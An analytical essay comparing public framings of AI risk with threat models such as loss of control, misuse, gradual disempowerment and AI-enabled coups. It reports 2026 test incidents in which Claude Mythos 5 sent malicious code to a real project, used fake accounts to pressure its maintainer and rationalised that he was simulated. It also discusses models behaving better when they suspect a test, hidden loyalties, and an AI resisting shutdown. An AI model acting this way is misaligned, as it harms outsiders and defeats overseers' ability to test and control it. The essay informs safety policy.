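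### Rogue machines: goals learned in training

The threat model behind the rogue-machine framing is loss of control. A common version runs as follows:

1. A company trains an AI system by rewarding outputs that score well with human raters or automatic graders.
2. The system learns to do whatever earns high scores, which may differ from what the company wanted.
3. Tests miss the difference because the system behaves well when it detects a test.
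4. People give the system long tasks and access to computers, money and the internet.
5. A rule or a person stands in the way of a task, and the system works around the obstacle.
6. Such systems become so capable that nobody can stop them.

Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, warned of this danger in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In *'Sock puppets'*, the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports his explanation that training gives models an incentive to get a high score, not to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and people who want to stop them cannot. Christiano called the chance of a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

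That is far above the 5 percent median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, though the survey asked about a different outcome. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

None of the six steps in the threat model requires consciousness. A chess program can trap an opponent's queen without experiencing anything, because it only has to choose moves that lead to a win. Malice isn't necessary either, since a system can harm people who are in its way. Telling people that AI isn't conscious, as the FrameWorks Institute advises, may calm them, but it doesn't address any of the six steps.

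#### What failures look like so far

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

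UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer had no connection to the exercise, and the attempt caused no real-world harm. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model had first tried permitted methods and failed. Some of the exercises were also faulty because their instructions prohibited using the network needed to solve them.

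In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, the model said more often that an attack would harm a real person as the evidence grew. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every trial. When the notes explicitly told it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 trials.

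The model often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid reasons, all supporting that convenient conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect because they lacked details of the training. The incident therefore illustrates steps 4 and 5 well. It makes step 2 more plausible without proving it, and it provides no example of step 6.

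In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of trials and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. None of the other six models exceeded 8 percent. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they suspected more often that they were in a safety test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized the test. That uncertainty is the problem in step 3. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret because in 89 percent of trials it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

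The rogue-machine framing correctly conveys that an AI system can exceed its instructions, deceive people and treat them as obstacles. It usually leaves out the training and the human decisions that gave the system the opportunity to do these things. Films and some warnings add hatred, an awakening or an ambition to rule. Mythos 5 showed none of these and was pursuing the goal its testers had set.

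#### The case for bad engineering

Sceptics can argue that this last fact undermines the whole threat model, because a system that cuts corners to finish an assigned task has not developed goals of its own, and better barriers may be enough to contain it. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called the OpenAI breakout "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* traces such cases to a misconfiguration that gave models internet access when testers had told them they had none.

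Other evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics. Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", though it had seen a willingness to misbehave in order to complete difficult tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed cases of four leading models sabotaging research. That study appeared in April, before the summer's incidents.

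Misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 kept attacking when its notes described a real person. OpenAI likewise concluded that its models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The main question, which no incident so far has settled, is whether this kind of recklessness will grow into a lasting pursuit of power across many tasks as systems become more capable.

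### Misused tools: biology and hacking

The misused-tool framing is close to the threat model for misuse. In this scenario, someone who wants to cause mass harm gets a capable AI model with weak or missing safeguards and uses it to fill gaps in their knowledge. They then have to produce a weapon and use it before anyone stops them. A cyberattack needs fewer physical steps than a biological one, so AI can help with more of it.

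The evidence of rising ability is stronger for hacking. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that, in a narrow set of tests, the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and the pace is increasing. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. Recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Restricting access to a closed model may therefore delay misuse by only a few months, because a company can't suspend a user who runs a model on their own computer.

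For biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That result does not establish that the models would provide such help, and according to the report, it is also hard to judge how far practical barriers still stop people who have the information.

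Those barriers are the sceptics' best argument. If a plot has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole plot succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If AI raises the chance to 80 percent for two of the steps, the plot's chance of success rises to 8 percent (0.5³ × 0.8²). The risk has more than doubled, but the plot will still probably fail. If one step is skilled laboratory work with a 1 percent chance of success and AI doesn't help with it, even perfect advice on every other step cannot raise the total above 1 percent.

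Safeguards can weaken the case further. UK AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and left their other abilities largely intact, although later training might undo it. The *International AI Safety Report* says it is uncertain whether hackers or defenders will gain more from AI. A sceptic can therefore accept every test result about ability and still doubt that disasters will become more common.

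The framing correctly includes human attackers but leaves out accidents and the companies that release models. It can also imply that AI is harmless when well-meaning people use it. The July tests contradict that, since the user was a government institute trying to make AI safer. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) quotes UK AISI's conclusion that harm can also arise when agents "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope", which the institute called "a shift in the risk landscape".

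### Benevolent overreach: losing influence without a takeover

The benevolent-overreach framing has no exact counterpart among the main threat models. The closest is gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe as a loss of human influence that requires no coordinated power-seeking by AI. They start by arguing that institutions serve people because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because institutions need their work. In the United States, pay for labor makes up about 60 percent of the economy, and consumer spending about 70 percent.

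The danger then develops in stages:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work and judgment.
2. Competition pushes companies and governments to use it, and those that refuse fall behind.
3. Money stops flowing mainly to workers, so businesses have less reason to make what people want.
4. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.
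6. People can no longer direct resources or decisions, and may eventually be unable to secure basic necessities.

People might stay comfortable for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The economy could grow quickly in both cases. Making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, because a company could intend every replacement of people with AI.

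The framing matches gradual loss of control in that nobody has to be hostile and people may welcome each step. But it omits competition, which drives the process in this threat model, and adds a belief that AI rule is good for people. A manager who replaces staff to keep up with a rival needs no such belief. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many systems and actors contributing. A message about a kindly AI that overrules people for their own good would therefore describe a different and less studied danger.

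*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes a broader distinction, drawn by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through less severe harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption, which weaken society until some shock makes it collapse. The same framing can cover both kinds of risk. Misuse, for example, could cause one devastating pandemic or years of fraud that destroy trust. The distinction also makes some near-term harms part of an existential threat model, so a warning about disinformation or job losses may still be about existential risk.

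Jedlička objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down, so society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. In reality, he argues, people would organize, strike, vote and quarrel. He compares public reactions to a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. Beliefs about AI could likewise change its course, and a convincing warning about disempowerment might help prevent it.

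Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that companies would use their economic power to weaken political resistance, and that AI could make it harder for people to coordinate. The growing opposition to data centers shows that people resist when they see local harm. It is less certain that they would resist a change that makes most services cheaper and better.

### Concentration of power: coups without soldiers

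*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes the threat model nearest to this framing. People who seize or abuse power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and other workers, who can refuse. AI could remove that check by doing those workers' jobs. A small group could then take control of a country and keep it with little cooperation from anyone else.

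They identify three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to one person. Someone inside a company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt. Or the leaders of a company or government project could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, develop weapons or hack opponents.

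The concentration-of-power framing is right that the danger comes from people, but in popular use it is often about wealth, as in the British messages about billionaires and wages. It can leave out a president or general who isn't rich, or the technical problem of finding a hidden loyalty inside a model. It may also add a suspicion that anyone who profits from AI wants to rule, but the threat model doesn't depend on that being true.

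A sceptic can point out that many people would have to make mistakes first. Armed forces would have to hand over weapons without adequate checks, inspectors would have to miss any hidden loyalty, and courts, rival companies and other countries would have to fail to respond. UK AISI also found that open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, which is evidence against a long monopoly. Davidson and colleagues worry that the leading developer could quickly pull away if AI automates AI research. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so they reason from past coups and from what future AI might do.

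### How well the framings fit

| Framing | Closest threat model | What it gets right | What it often leaves out | What it may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue machine | Loss of control through goals learned in training | AI can break rules and deceive people | Training incentives and developers' decisions | Consciousness, hatred or a wish to rule |
| Misused tool | Biological and cyber misuse | People with harmful aims can gain new abilities | Accidents, unintended actions and practical barriers | The idea that AI is safe in good hands |
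| Benevolent overreach | Gradual disempowerment | People can lose control without a hostile act | Competition and dependence on many systems | A single well-meaning ruler |
| Concentration of power | AI-enabled coups | AI can replace the people whose refusal limits rulers | Hidden loyalties and leaders who aren't rich | The idea that great wealth is the same as political control |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses eight kinds of risk, which provide a rough check on how much of the recognized field these framings cover. Four involve malicious use and fit the misused-tool framing: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control fits the rogue-machine framing. Risks to human autonomy, such as relying on AI so much that one's own judgment weakens, partly fit benevolent overreach.

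The remaining two, unreliable systems and effects on the labor market, are closer to the near-harm framing. The four framings therefore cover about six of the eight risks. None of the eight is specifically about a small group seizing power, which is the subject of the concentration-of-power framing. This count reflects which risks the report covers, not how dangerous they are. The report concentrates on risks from general-purpose AI for which there is evidence to assess, and nobody has attempted this kind of coup, so there is little to study. The report's judgment that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control also predates the incidents of summer 2026.

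### What a mismatch costs

Each framing makes some policies seem obvious and others beside the point.

| Framing | Policies it suggests | What those policies could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue machine | Tests for deception, secure containment, shutdown powers | An obedient system that helps a terrorist or a coup leader |
| Misused tool | Penalties for users, identity checks, limits on access | Harm by a system whose user meant well |
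| Benevolent overreach | Human approval, rights of appeal, the power to take tasks back | Competition that turns human approval into a formality |
| Concentration of power | Independent oversight, audits for hidden loyalties, wider access to AI | A system that its owners cannot control either |

In the July tests, penalties for users would not have helped, because UK AISI had not asked for an attack on outsiders. Access limits would not have helped either, since a government testing institute would be among the first organizations to get access. Stronger containment would have helped, and the institute has since tightened its test environments. But containment does little to stop a criminal who gets exactly the help they ask for.

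Controlling AI does not remove every danger. A perfectly obedient AI would not go rogue, but it would be ideal for carrying out a coup. An official who could switch off everyone else's AI would also have a great deal of power. Laws written only to stop rogue machines might give that power to one office without requiring anyone to supervise it.

Some remedies also conflict with each other. Limiting the most capable models to a few approved organizations makes misuse harder, but it creates the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Sharing the models more widely weakens a monopoly but gives more people a chance to misuse them. One compromise is to let several independent institutions use and inspect a model without releasing it to everyone.

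In a crisis, the public may not know which framing applies. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's concern that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and exploit their disagreements. If a government then tried to shut it down, people might be unable to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or a government or company was abusing it. Those who had heard only about power-hungry governments might oppose a necessary shutdown, while those who had heard only about rogue machines might accept a seizure of power that an official presented as a necessary shutdown.
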